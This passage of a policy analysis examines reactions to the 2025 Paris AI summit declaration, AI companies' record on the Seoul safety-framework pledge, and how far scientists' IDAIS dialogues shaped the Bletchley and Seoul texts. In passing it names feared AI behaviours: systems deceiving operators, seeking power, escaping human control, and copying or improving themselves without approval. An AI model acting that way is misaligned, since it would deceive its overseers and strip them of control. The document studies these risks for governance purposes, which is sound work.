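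## How did scientists and AI developers react?

The harshest criticism of the Paris declaration came from Stuart Russell, one of the four scientists who convened IDAIS, before anyone had signed it. He called its failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer reports that he was judging the leaked draft of 30 January. The final text adds nothing about catastrophe, so his criticism applies to it too.

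### The critics

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft ignored the danger from superintelligent systems, which company heads themselves admit could end all life on Earth. Herbie Bradley, the former employee of Britain's AI safety institute, objected that it contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems. An anonymous expert on AI governance thought governments should at least have declared that they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks as well as people or better. Governments could have satisfied Bradley and the anonymous expert by adding a sentence or two, without adopting any red line or threshold.

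Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said of the final version that "appeasing words that lack substance represent a step backwards" for international cooperation (Davies, *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Euronews). He also thought the lack of substance was why some countries had not signed. That fits what Britain said about its refusal, but no report suggests that the United States wanted a stronger text.

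According to CSIS, Tegmark's institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious. That makes sense if a weak agreement is worse than none, for example because governments can use it to claim they have dealt with the problem. But the other governments can't tell from a refusal what they should add. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, was also glad that the United States and Britain didn't sign. He complained that the drafters had ignored the risks of advanced AI and instead written platitudes about diversity and too much about energy use. He thought they had split the international community over the wrong issues.

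Bengio's best-known comment is about the summit rather than the declaration. He wrote on X that science shows major risks, near enough that world leaders need to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity", as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). He had a personal stake because he had chaired the safety report that the signatories left out, as did Russell, who had helped convene the dialogues whose requests they had ignored. But both men had been warning about these risks long before Paris, so wounded pride is unlikely to be the main reason for their criticism.

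### Bengio and Fu Ying

The signatories of the IDAIS statements did not all agree in Paris. Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice-minister who joked about the length of Bengio's safety report, is a signatory, as is Bengio. Their exchange took place just before the summit and was not about the declaration, but it shows where the two disagreed.

Two accounts of the panel differ in tone. The BBC had a reason to play up the clash, and its *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes "heated exchanges" and has Fu poking fun at the safety report and then at the name "AI Safety Institute". She explained that China had called its own body a network because there were already plenty of institutes and the word emphasised collaboration. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a centre at Fu's own university, which had a reason to play down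 the clash, leaves out the jokes. In that version, she said the safety report had attracted much attention in China and found its passage on how the decisions of societies and governments will determine AI's path "particularly thought provoking".

Fu and Bengio argued about the safety of open-source AI. Fu thought it was safer because more people can find and fix its faults, and that the secrecy of the big American companies was the greater worry. Bengio replied that criminals can misuse a model that anyone can download. He conceded that it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI does not publish.

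The scientists had left the question of open models out of their Beijing and Venice statements. The question also divides China and the United States commercially, since DeepSeek had just shown how far a Chinese company could get with an open model, while most of the large American companies kept their technology closed. The scientists might have found it much harder to reach a consensus if they had tried to include open models in their red lines.

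Fu also put more weight on geopolitics. She described three levels of concern: the risks of using AI, the risks of the technology itself, and political interference in scientific cooperation, for which she mainly blamed American efforts to block China's progress. But she did not dismiss loss of control. At a 2019 meeting in Beijing, she recalled, she had told Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against each other.

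### The people who welcomed the change

Some people who study AI did not want governments to concentrate on catastrophe. In *The Paris AI Summit*, published by Oxford's AI ethics institute two days after the declaration, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called it "a welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats and towards concerns such as human rights, sustainability and, above all, work.

They argue mainly about what regulation is for and do not try to show that the extreme risks are unreal. They think a good future for workers would require antitrust enforcement, incentives for AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and unions strong enough to influence how employers use it. Making safety the main heading for all AI regulation does not lead to any of these. This is a fair criticism of a narrow agenda, but it doesn't require dropping catastrophic risk. The Bletchley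 Declaration had mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy alongside the frontier risks, so governments had already shown that a short declaration can cover both.

Tasioulas and colleagues were also unhappy with the outcome in Paris. They regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation, and thought the two refusals to sign might matter more than the declaration's text.

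In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) argued that the process begun at Bletchley deserved to end. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, took his title from Tegmark, who had told the Financial Times that Paris had "guillotined" that process. In his account, the public warnings about extinction in 2023 left policymakers embarrassed to endorse science fiction but afraid to dismiss it, so they settled on "AI safety", a phrase broad enough to cover real dangers while keeping the pessimists happy. He hoped that Paris would marginalise existential risks for good, and regretted that the United States and Britain had not helped by signing.

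MacCarthy then lists the risks he considers real, and much of his list resembles the IDAIS statements. It includes amateurs developing chemical or biological weapons, new kinds of cyberattack, and disinformation. He wants public institutes to keep testing models for these risks. He praised the Paris declaration for leaving out speculative risks, but it covers only disinformation from his own list.

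The remaining disagreement between MacCarthy and the scientists is about loss of control. He calls such fears "far-fetched" but does not discuss the evidence in the safety report or the experiments on deceptive models that Bengio described that week. Those experiments put models in artificial situations, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt how far their results apply to ordinary use, but MacCarthy does not make that argument.

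More sceptics spoke at the summit's official science conference on 6 and 7 February. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), a summary by the hosts, reports a consensus that AGI did not exist and might never arrive in its classical form. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that machine learning in its current form was limited and that AI would need a true representation of the world to reason and plan. The conference had 94 speakers, so "consensus" may overstate how much they agreed. AI could also be dangerous even if AGI never arrived, because a model does not have to match people at everything to help somebody make a weapon.

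Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to the whole idea of regulating models. He argued that regulators should look at the "equilibria" of a system, not its algorithms. An equilibrium here is the pattern that people, companies and software settle into once they have adjusted to one another, such as the prices in an online market. A harmless algorithm can contribute to a bad pattern, and tests of the algorithm alone will not reveal it. Jordan's approach suits harms that build up through many interactions, such as lost jobs, better than it suits the dangers behind the Beijing red lines, where a single use of a model could cause a disaster.

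Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, told the same conference that "we must go beyond mere AI safety" and ask how AI systems could serve citizens and strengthen democracy. Most of the scientists there also favoured open-source AI, to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. LeCun's employer, Meta, had a commercial interest in that view because it released its own models openly, but Jordan and Allen had no obvious interest of that kind.

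Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who gave the summit's opening keynote, wanted governments to "lead with science, not science fiction". In the Stanford HAI interview *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), she recommends pragmatic rules that create guardrails while protecting innovation. Responding in the same interview, her colleague Rob Reich, a political theorist, accepts that AI consciousness is still science fiction but thinks dismissing safety to go faster shows "a dangerous myopia", given that the heads of three leading AI companies expected radical change soon.

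Reich also disputes Vice-President Vance's suspicion, raised in Paris, that big companies call for safety rules to keep out competitors. Reich thinks DeepSeek's success disproves this, presumably because a newcomer had caught up cheaply despite the talk of safety. This is only partly convincing, because DeepSeek had not faced the compulsory registration and safety cases that the scientists wanted, so its success doesn't show that such rules would be harmless to newcomers.

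A coalition that included Amnesty International and the French human rights league LDH called existential risks "a distraction" from the harm AI was already doing, in a Le Monde op-ed reproduced in European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025). If extreme risks had been drawing attention away from everyday ones, a declaration that left out extreme risks should have been stronger on everyday harms. Specialists on those harms mostly did not find it strong, though one text is limited evidence.

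### Weak on its own subjects

David Leslie, who directs research on ethics at the Alan Turing Institute in London, thought the declaration did not "adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms" that researchers had been documenting for years. He also wanted the summit to discuss the terms on which large technology companies deal with smaller countries, especially poorer ones, and who gets access to computing power. Without fairer terms, he said, there were real barriers to the inclusive innovation the signatories said they wanted.

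Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique said that when so many governments draft a text together, they often end up with platitudes. Words like "sustainable" and "inclusive", she said, are "devoid of any meaning" unless everyone understands them the same way. On fundamental rights, she thought the signatories had "just committed to talking more", but she looked forward to the observatory on AI's energy use. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a governance think tank, had seen only the draft. He called the observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest AI platform "promising", but wanted stronger international action against systemic risks.

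Campaigners against the power of big technology companies were more worried about the rest of the summit. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute in New York and attended as delegates, supported the French plan for public interest AI but expected it to fail unless governments also tackled a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". They wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all, which goes well beyond the declaration's observatories on jobs. They were also alarmed by the prominence of military AI at a summit whose declaration covers only civil uses.

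In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp objected to the Coalition for Sustainable AI, another French initiative at the summit, because its founding document contained no enforceable obligations. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, refused to join what it regarded as window-dressing. They welcomed Current AI, the new foundation, but thought most of the announcements amounted to more money for bigger models.

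Many of these people called Paris a missed opportunity, but for very different reasons. Bengio wanted leaders to confront the risks that his report described, and Tasioulas and colleagues wanted democracies to agree on regulation. Müller and Spielkamp wanted an alternative to ever larger models. MacCarthy thought Britain and America had missed a chance to end the focus on existential risk by signing the declaration. Counting how many critics used the phrase would therefore greatly exaggerate support for the scientists' agenda.

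### What the developers said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most widely quoted description of the summit as a "missed opportunity". His statement, published by Anthropic, does not mention the declaration. He expected AI systems to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted three issues to top the next summit's agenda.

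- Democracies should stay ahead in AI, so that authoritarian countries cannot use it to dominate the world militarily. He called for more attention to controlling the supply of chips and the machines that make them.
- Governments should deal with the security risks, from terrorists using AI to build weapons to powerful systems acting on their own. They should make companies be open about their safety plans and help outside evaluators to measure the dangers.
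- Governments should track how AI changes the economy and later make sure that everyone shares the gains.

His position on security was close to the scientists'. He cited the safety report, which the governments had not done, and his call for outside evaluation resembles the scientists' request for independent audits. He did not ask for the registration or red lines they wanted.

Amodei's first issue conflicts with the approach of IDAIS, which assumes that Chinese and Western experts can agree on safety measures that both sides will keep. If democracies must also hold China back, China has less reason to accept limits or let inspectors in. Anthropic stood to gain from chip restrictions, which would hinder its Chinese competitors. It had also had a safety policy since September 2023, the first of its kind, so a requirement to disclose such policies would have been less of a burden on it than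 on companies without one. These interests don't make Amodei wrong, but they gave governments reason to check his proposals against those of people who were not selling AI.

Amodei's economic criticism of the summit was a little harsh. The declaration's observatories on jobs come close to the monitoring he requested, though they do not cover how to share the economic gains.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, ended his speech by saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out". *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025) names other risks, including inaccurate answers, deepfakes, and effects on jobs and energy, but nothing catastrophic. He wanted governments to rely on existing laws where they could, fill the gaps, and keep their rules consistent across borders. Google had a commercial interest in optimism, since it was planning to spend about $75 billion on infrastructure that year and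 was asking Europeans to adopt AI faster.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, sounded more like the scientists. He told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He said rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and that the summit's outcome was not encouraging. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he said. He also worried about open models. Google had published a lot of its research, but he asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from using general-purpose AI for harm. He had no particular plan for getting countries to cooperate.

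Hassabis's comments on timing caused some confusion. During the summit he warned that AGI could arrive within five years, according to Transformer, but he also called AI overhyped in the near term. He later told reporters he had meant only that AI would not be a "silver bullet" for everything in the next couple of years, ITPro reports. The two remarks are compatible, but a minister who wanted to delay action could easily have remembered only the one about hype.

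OpenAI's statement, issued four days before the declaration, was mostly about growth. OpenAI (2025) looked forward to discussing how AI could help the economy and listed French businesses that used its products. It also reported on its safety promises, saying it had published reports on five new systems since Seoul, had let the British and American institutes test two of its models, and was revising its safety framework. It called itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments had signed.

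Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in Le Monde that "we must allow innovators to innovate", as quoted by Zawya. At the summit he told Axios that the energy was very different from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and that people were excited and felt that maybe they could work out how to make AI safe. Other OpenAI executives said that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. Their account is second-hand and their company wanted data centres, but it is consistent with what the leaders were saying in public.

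Altman's emphasis had changed by June 2026, when he told the G7 leaders at Evian in France, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (The Star, *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, 2026). Two weeks later he proposed an international forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026).

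Like the scientists' Beijing statement, Altman's proposal tied access to compliance. But the scientists wanted multilateral institutions that included China to be in charge, while Altman wanted the United States to lead, which would probably suit an American company better.

Microsoft's public response was measured. Natasha Crampton, who led its delegation, wrote the following week in *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* (Crampton, 2025) that the safety report "deserves close review by all stakeholders" and should prompt more research. She also supported the UN scientific panel and ROOST, a new non-profit that offers free safety tools. She did not comment on the declaration, but she saw room for both the safety report and the UN panel, a position its drafters evidently had not felt able to include.

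LeCun spoke most clearly for Meta that week, and he talked about research. He had opposed tight control of AI since at least 2023, when he signed Mozilla's statement on openness.

Mistral, the French developer, had the most to gain from a friendly summit. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called there for Europe and the world to adopt AI faster. He and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had also signed a letter in favour of AI public goods (Fortune, 2025). A year later, in an interview at the New Delhi summit, Mensch dismissed American executives' warnings of extreme risk as "mostly distraction tactics". He thought the real danger was that a few AI assistants would influence how people think and vote. That concern is serious, but it also supports the case for a European alternative to those assistants.

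Hugging Face is the only AI developer among the signatories, and it appears only on the Élysée's first list. Its business is hosting open models, so a declaration that favoured open AI and public goods suited it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several large AI companies, was also on the first list. Its head, Rebecca Finlay, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening", even if the official results showed no tangible progress.

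### What the companies did

Sixteen companies made the Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how the twenty stood about a month later.

| By March 2025 | The original sixteen | Joined after Seoul |
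|---|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (in draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Had published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Had not published one | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had therefore done roughly what they promised, though several did so late. Wildeford credits Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI with new frameworks shortly before the summit. He takes this as a sign that the deadline worked. He is probably right, since it is hard to see why so many companies would otherwise have finished in the same few weeks.

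Executives' remarks in Paris were a poor guide to what their companies had done. Pichai spoke about missing out and Altman about letting innovators innovate, but Google and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks. Zhipu AI had not published one, although its chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing. 01.AI and MiniMax, the other two Chinese companies that had made the pledge, had not published one either. DeepSeek, which was widely discussed in Paris, had never made the pledge.

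Mistral's missing framework was the most awkward for the hosts. President Macron was promoting the company as proof that France was back in the AI race, and its co-founder Cédric O was a former French digital minister. Wildeford noticed that nobody seemed to care that the framework was missing. He concluded that a voluntary pledge works only as long as someone is willing to shame the companies that break it. The summit was the natural occasion to do that, but France would have had to start by shaming Mistral.

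The companies that had kept the pledge got little attention either. According to CSIS, none of them presented its framework at the summit. They showed new products instead.

METR's list shows only whether a document exists, and METR warns that including one is not an endorsement. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test by checking whether each company had kept every part of the Seoul pledge. It found that most had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. The two results are consistent, because a company can publish a framework that leaves out things it promised. Wildeford was pleased with the new frameworks but thought that most company commitments still lacked clear thresholds, ways of noticing when a model reaches one, and a plan for what to do then. Governments had hoped to fill these same gaps with their own proposals on thresholds.

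Some frameworks improved after the summit. By December 2025 xAI had replaced its draft with a full version, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had revised theirs. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the same month, counts twelve of the twenty companies as keeping the pledge, no more than in the weeks after Paris. The six that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu, were the same six METR had identified earlier.

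## How far had the dialogues shaped the earlier summit texts?

The Paris declaration may contain so little of the scientists' agenda because governments had never taken much from the scientists. The Bletchley and Seoul texts share some ideas with the IDAIS statements, but officials may have had those ideas already, or they and the scientists may have read the same research.

### What would count as influence

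A convincing case that the dialogues shaped a summit text would meet four conditions:

- Timing: the scientists made the request before officials had settled the text.
- Access: the request reached the people who were drafting it.
- Distinctiveness: the two texts share unusual wording or an unusual proposal, and not just a general worry.
- No better explanation: the drafters had no other likely source.

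A dialogue statement that appeared too late can be ruled out as an influence on a summit text, but one that appeared in time is only weak evidence of influence, because many people publish advice before a summit. Testimony from a drafter would be stronger evidence than any comparison of texts, but no official who worked on the Bletchley or Seoul text seems to have publicly credited the dialogues.

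These conditions would miss influence that leaves no trace in the wording. For example, a dialogue might reassure a hesitant government that scientists in a rival country share a concern, and so help it accept a sentence somebody else wrote.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government had decided the Bletchley summit's focus before the scientists met. On 4 September 2023 it published five objectives, including a shared understanding of frontier risks and collaboration on safety research. Three weeks later it issued an introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which names two dangers as the focus: misuse, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control. Officials revised that page as late as 31 October, but their draft declaration of 16 October already included the same two dangers.

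The British officials' draft also had the declaration's most alarming phrase, "significant, even catastrophic, harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). The scientists' meeting began two days after the date on the draft and ran from 18 to 20 October, according to a footnote in the ITU's AI governance report.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
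|---|---|
| 4 September | Britain publishes the summit's five objectives |
| 25 September | Britain publishes its introduction to the summit |
| 16 October | Date on the draft declaration |
| 18–20 October | Scientists meet at Ditchley Park |
| 25 October | Officials' target for the final wording; Britain publishes a discussion paper on frontier AI |
| 31 October | IDAIS publishes the Ditchley statement |
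| 1 November | Countries at Bletchley agree the declaration |

The scientists' published statement came too late to influence the declaration. Officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October, six days before the statement came out, and the countries agreed the declaration on the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). If the scientists influenced the text at all, someone must have passed their ideas from Ditchley to the drafters privately, probably within about five days.

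It is unclear whether anyone briefed officials on the statement. CHAI's press release mentions no such briefing, though the organisers' later releases describe meetings with officials in Beijing and Venice. Sana Khareghani, a participant who signed the statement, used to run the British government's Office for AI and would have known which officials to contact.

The UK government also published a summary of its consultations before the summit. It mentions 24 events and names six partner organisations, including the Royal Society and the British Standards Institution, but not the Ditchley dialogue. The omission is weak evidence, because the partnerships were meant to gather domestic views and the dialogue was an international meeting.

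Bengio also reached British officials outside IDAIS. He was one of eight experts who reviewed the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). The reviewers only offered comments, and the paper does not represent their views. Still, the government was already hearing directly from the best-known IDAIS convener, so his influence is hard to separate from that of the dialogues.

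Most of the changes that negotiators made after 16 October moved the text away from the scientists' position. In the draft, officials had warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final declaration mentions only "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The draft's "most dangerous capabilities" became "most significant capabilities", and the "potentially dangerous" capabilities of developers' systems became "potentially harmful" ones. The scientists are unlikely to have asked for these changes, since they had just agreed that future systems might escape human control.

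Two phrases in the final text look a little like Ditchley. One, the new wording about human intent, resembles the scientists' call for AI systems to be "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent". But this is close to the standard definition of alignment, and Britain had already referred to systems "aligned with our values and intentions" in its own introduction to the summit.

The other is the research network that governments promised to support, which resembles the "global network" in the Ditchley statement. It is the best candidate for influence at Bletchley because Milligan and Deutsch do not mention a network in their account of the draft. However, they quoted only parts of the draft, so it may already have included the network. Research collaboration had also been a British objective since 4 September.

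The earlier summit texts included none of the scientists' more unusual proposals, such as spending a third of research budgets on safety or requiring operators to shut down every copy of a dangerous system. Those proposals would have been much better evidence of the dialogues' influence, because it would have been hard to doubt where the governments got them.

Even compulsory registration would not have proved that the dialogues shaped the summit texts. In their guide for dialogue organisers, Guest and colleagues suggested that participants might discuss licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, tracking of computing clusters and better monitoring of incidents. They took the core of this plan from two papers by many of the leading researchers in the field, published earlier in 2023. The Ditchley requests are similar, so a government that adopted them could have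 taken them from those papers rather than from the dialogues.

### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

The scientists' red lines could have influenced the Seoul ministerial statement, since they were agreed in March 2024, more than two months before the ministers met. Paragraph 1.4 of the statement seems to echo them. But two British government papers from the previous autumn also deal with AI systems that copy themselves, so the red lines are not the only possible source.

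| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| British discussion paper, October 2023 | "Autonomous replication and adaptation" |
| British paper on its AI safety institute, November 2023 | "autonomously replicating, and adapting to human attempts to intervene" |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" |

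The ministers at Seoul almost certainly did not take the term autonomous replication and adaptation from the Beijing statement. The UK government had listed three abilities in its discussion paper that might help an AI system escape control: manipulation, cyber offence, and autonomous replication and adaptation. The ministers listed getting round safeguards, "manipulation and deception", and autonomous replication and adaptation. The scientists in Beijing had not mentioned adaptation. Their rule on replication also covers self-improvement in the same sentence, but the AI Seoul Summit text leaves self-improvement out.

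British officials had in turn taken the idea from people who test AI models. The officials wrote that no existing system could replicate and adapt on its own, but that recent research had found that AI agents could do some of the tasks involved. Paul Christiano, another reviewer of the discussion paper, founded the Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

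Together, the two British papers touch on the subject of every Beijing red line. Both cover weapons, cyberattacks and replication. The discussion paper also covers systems that try to increase their own influence, which the scientists called "power seeking". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) includes plans to test whether models could deceive their operators, and perhaps whether people could use AI to create more powerful systems. The Beijing statement came four months later, and one of the scientists' conveners had reviewed the discussion paper, so the scientists may have drawn on British government work or the research behind it.

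British officials had listed abilities to measure, and the scientists turned that list into a prohibition on what any system should do or be able to do. The ministers did not adopt the prohibition. They wrote that such abilities "could" pose severe risks and that governments should gather more data.

This leaves the four words "without explicit human approval", which appear in both the Beijing and Seoul texts but not in the British passages on replication. Companies routinely copy their own models to run them on many servers, so any description of dangerous replication has to exclude copying that people have ordered, and two groups could have chosen the same words to do so. But there were many other ways to put it, such as "unauthorised" or "without human control", and "explicit" is a fairly particular choice. Borrowing and coincidence are about equally likely.

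The phrase could have reached the drafters in several ways. Bengio had signed the Beijing statement and was chairing the safety report, whose interim edition the ministers had. Kwok-Yan Lam, another Beijing signatory, came from Singapore, whose government adopted the Seoul text. None of this shows that either man suggested the phrase to anyone.

The clearest evidence that the Beijing statement reached the Seoul summit is a speech to the ministers' session by Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI. Concordia, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to Seoul. Tse told the session that they could draw on the five red lines agreed in Beijing, including those on deception and autonomous replication. He wanted governments to agree on red lines, keep testing for early signs that a system was approaching one, and prepare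 responses for when it crossed a threshold.

Tse's two examples are also the two Beijing red lines that appear in paragraph 1.4. But he spoke at the session on 22 May, the day the ministers issued their statement. Its preamble describes the text as "based on the discussion" at that session, but this phrase is conventional. Governments normally negotiate these documents in advance, so Tse was probably too late to affect the wording. His speech shows that ministers heard about the Beijing red lines, but it doesn't establish that they acted on them.

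Press coverage made the connection look closer than it was. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* refers to 27 nations setting "red lines", a term the ministers did not use. In the same article, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, calls for international agreement on red lines. The scientists may have helped popularise the term in AI policy, but they did not introduce it. Participants in Britain's consultations in autumn 2023 had already asked the government to be clear about its "red lines for deployment".

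On thresholds, any influence must have run from the ministers to the scientists, since the ministers announced their plan before the scientists met in Venice. That meeting had sessions on both early-warning thresholds and AI safety institutes, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, so the scientists were partly responding to what governments had started.

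The dialogues may have had more effect on Chinese companies. Two of the three that made the Seoul pledge had leaders who had been involved in the Beijing dialogue. Zhipu AI's chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, had met the scientists on the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

That is suggestive, but the numbers are tiny, and companies that already cared about safety may have been more willing to do both. ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing statement, but the company did not join the pledge. The contact also led to little action, since neither Zhipu nor 01.AI kept the pledge.

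### Claims by participants and observers

Some people close to the dialogues claim they had much more influence. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four conveners, said after the Venice meeting that "many governments", including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a source for their policies and regulations. The organisers published his remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Zhang did not name any policy, regulation or official. He is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, so his claim about China deserves some weight, but he also had a reason to present his own project as a success.

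Even if he is right about China, that does not help explain the Seoul text. The officials known to have heard the red lines directly from the scientists in March 2024 were Chinese, and China did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting mentions no British or South Korean officials.

The ITU makes the strongest claim by an outside body. In its 2025 report on AI governance, it says that unofficial dialogues "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", and cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples. The ITU is a UN agency with no obvious stake in IDAIS, so its account would be valuable if it had evidence of its own.

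Its footnote instead cites *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025). They compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find subjects on which future dialogues might make progress. The comparison does not show how officials drafted past agreements. In the summary, the researchers mention only that Track II dialogues have become more common. In the conference version, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, they also credit such dialogues with advancing cooperation, but give no evidence that one changed an official text.

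The source is also not independent. Saad Siddiqui, the lead author, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and he signed the Venice statement. A reader who finds the same claim in an organisers' press release and a UN report could easily mistake them for separate confirmations, though both come from people involved in the dialogues.

The ITU's next sentence, on what the dialogues have discussed, cites the guide by Guest and colleagues and dates it April 2025. The guide dates from October 2023, so it could not have covered later meetings. Guest, Aird and Heide wrote about what such dialogues could achieve, and hoped they might be a "stepping stone" to cooperation between governments. Heide had helped to develop IDAIS.

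Nobody has identified a sentence in a summit text that came from an IDAIS statement, a drafter who read one, or a government that changed its position because of one. These claims could still be true, since officials often use outside ideas without crediting them, and participants in a private conversation may be unable to say what resulted from it.

### Words, institutions and duties

Scientists can influence the words governments use, the institutions they set up, or the duties they impose. The case that the dialogues had influence is strongest for wording. They may have contributed a short phrase at Seoul, and Tse made sure that ministers heard about the Beijing red lines.

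The case that the dialogues shaped institutions is weaker. Britain built its AI safety institute from its existing Frontier AI Taskforce, which it presented as the first state body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Before the scientists had finished their first meeting, Britain had also proposed an international panel to write a yearly "state of the science" report, according to Milligan and Deutsch. It then chose Bengio to lead that project, but he was an obvious candidate even without IDAIS, because he had won the Turing Award and was already advising on Britain's discussion paper.

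Cooperation between the institutes has a similar history. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) presents this as a continuation of the Bletchley summit and its leaders' session on safety testing. The Ditchley request for a global network may have added to support for this cooperation, but governments had their own reasons to connect institutes that were about to test the same companies' models.

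Neither summit text made any rule compulsory, so there are no binding duties to trace to the dialogues. Even Britain's institute, the most advanced of its kind at the time, was "not a regulator" and would neither take responsibility for release decisions nor declare any system safe.

Public evidence therefore supports the view that the dialogues had only a shallow influence on the texts. The scientists came too late to set the agenda at Bletchley, and any effect they had on the wording was small. Four words in the Seoul text may have come from them, but these only qualified a danger that British officials had already named. The public evidence cannot rule out a larger private influence, especially in China.

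### What the Paris text can add

Governments dropped some of their own ideas in Paris, so an omission from the declaration does not show where the earlier wording came from, or that the scientists had no influence on it. The dropped ideas included the warning of catastrophic harm, which was in Britain's draft before the scientists met, and the ministers' own plan for severe-risk thresholds, which they abandoned within nine months.

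A longer list of matches at Seoul also would not have proved that the scientists had influence there and lost it in Paris. If the scientists and the summit drafters relied on the same research, the matches could have disappeared simply because the Paris drafters were interested in other subjects.

Paris gives some evidence of how much support the scientists had built up. All three statements were public by February 2025, so none of their requests came too late to be considered. If many governments had been using the statements to make policy, as Zhang claimed, at least one might have insisted on a sentence about catastrophic risk. There is no public sign that any did. This is modest evidence against the stronger versions of his claim, because governments commented on the drafts in private, and one may have asked for such a sentence and failed to get it.

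The drafts and comments that governments exchanged before each summit would be much better evidence. If officials released the Seoul drafts, for example, researchers might be able to see when "without explicit human approval" entered paragraph 1.4 and which government proposed it.

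## Did the frontier-risk agenda depend on Britain as host?

If the scientists had little influence on the Bletchley and Seoul texts, the British government is the obvious candidate for who put frontier risk into them. Britain chose the subject for Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, but in Paris it was one guest among many. If so, the scientists' agenda seemed to advance only because a host government happened to share their worries, and it stalled when France took over as host.

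The pattern is consistent with the agenda depending on Britain as host, but it rests on three summits. Britain hosted or co-hosted the first two, and both took place while Joe Biden was the American president. A new host, a new administration in Washington and a general loss of interest in AI risk would each have produced much the same pattern. The dates of the main decisions and the events after Paris help to separate these causes.

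### What Britain wanted

The British government's interest in catastrophic risk was new. Its AI white paper of March 2023 had described existential risks only as "high impact, low probability". Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June. By then hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence letter comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

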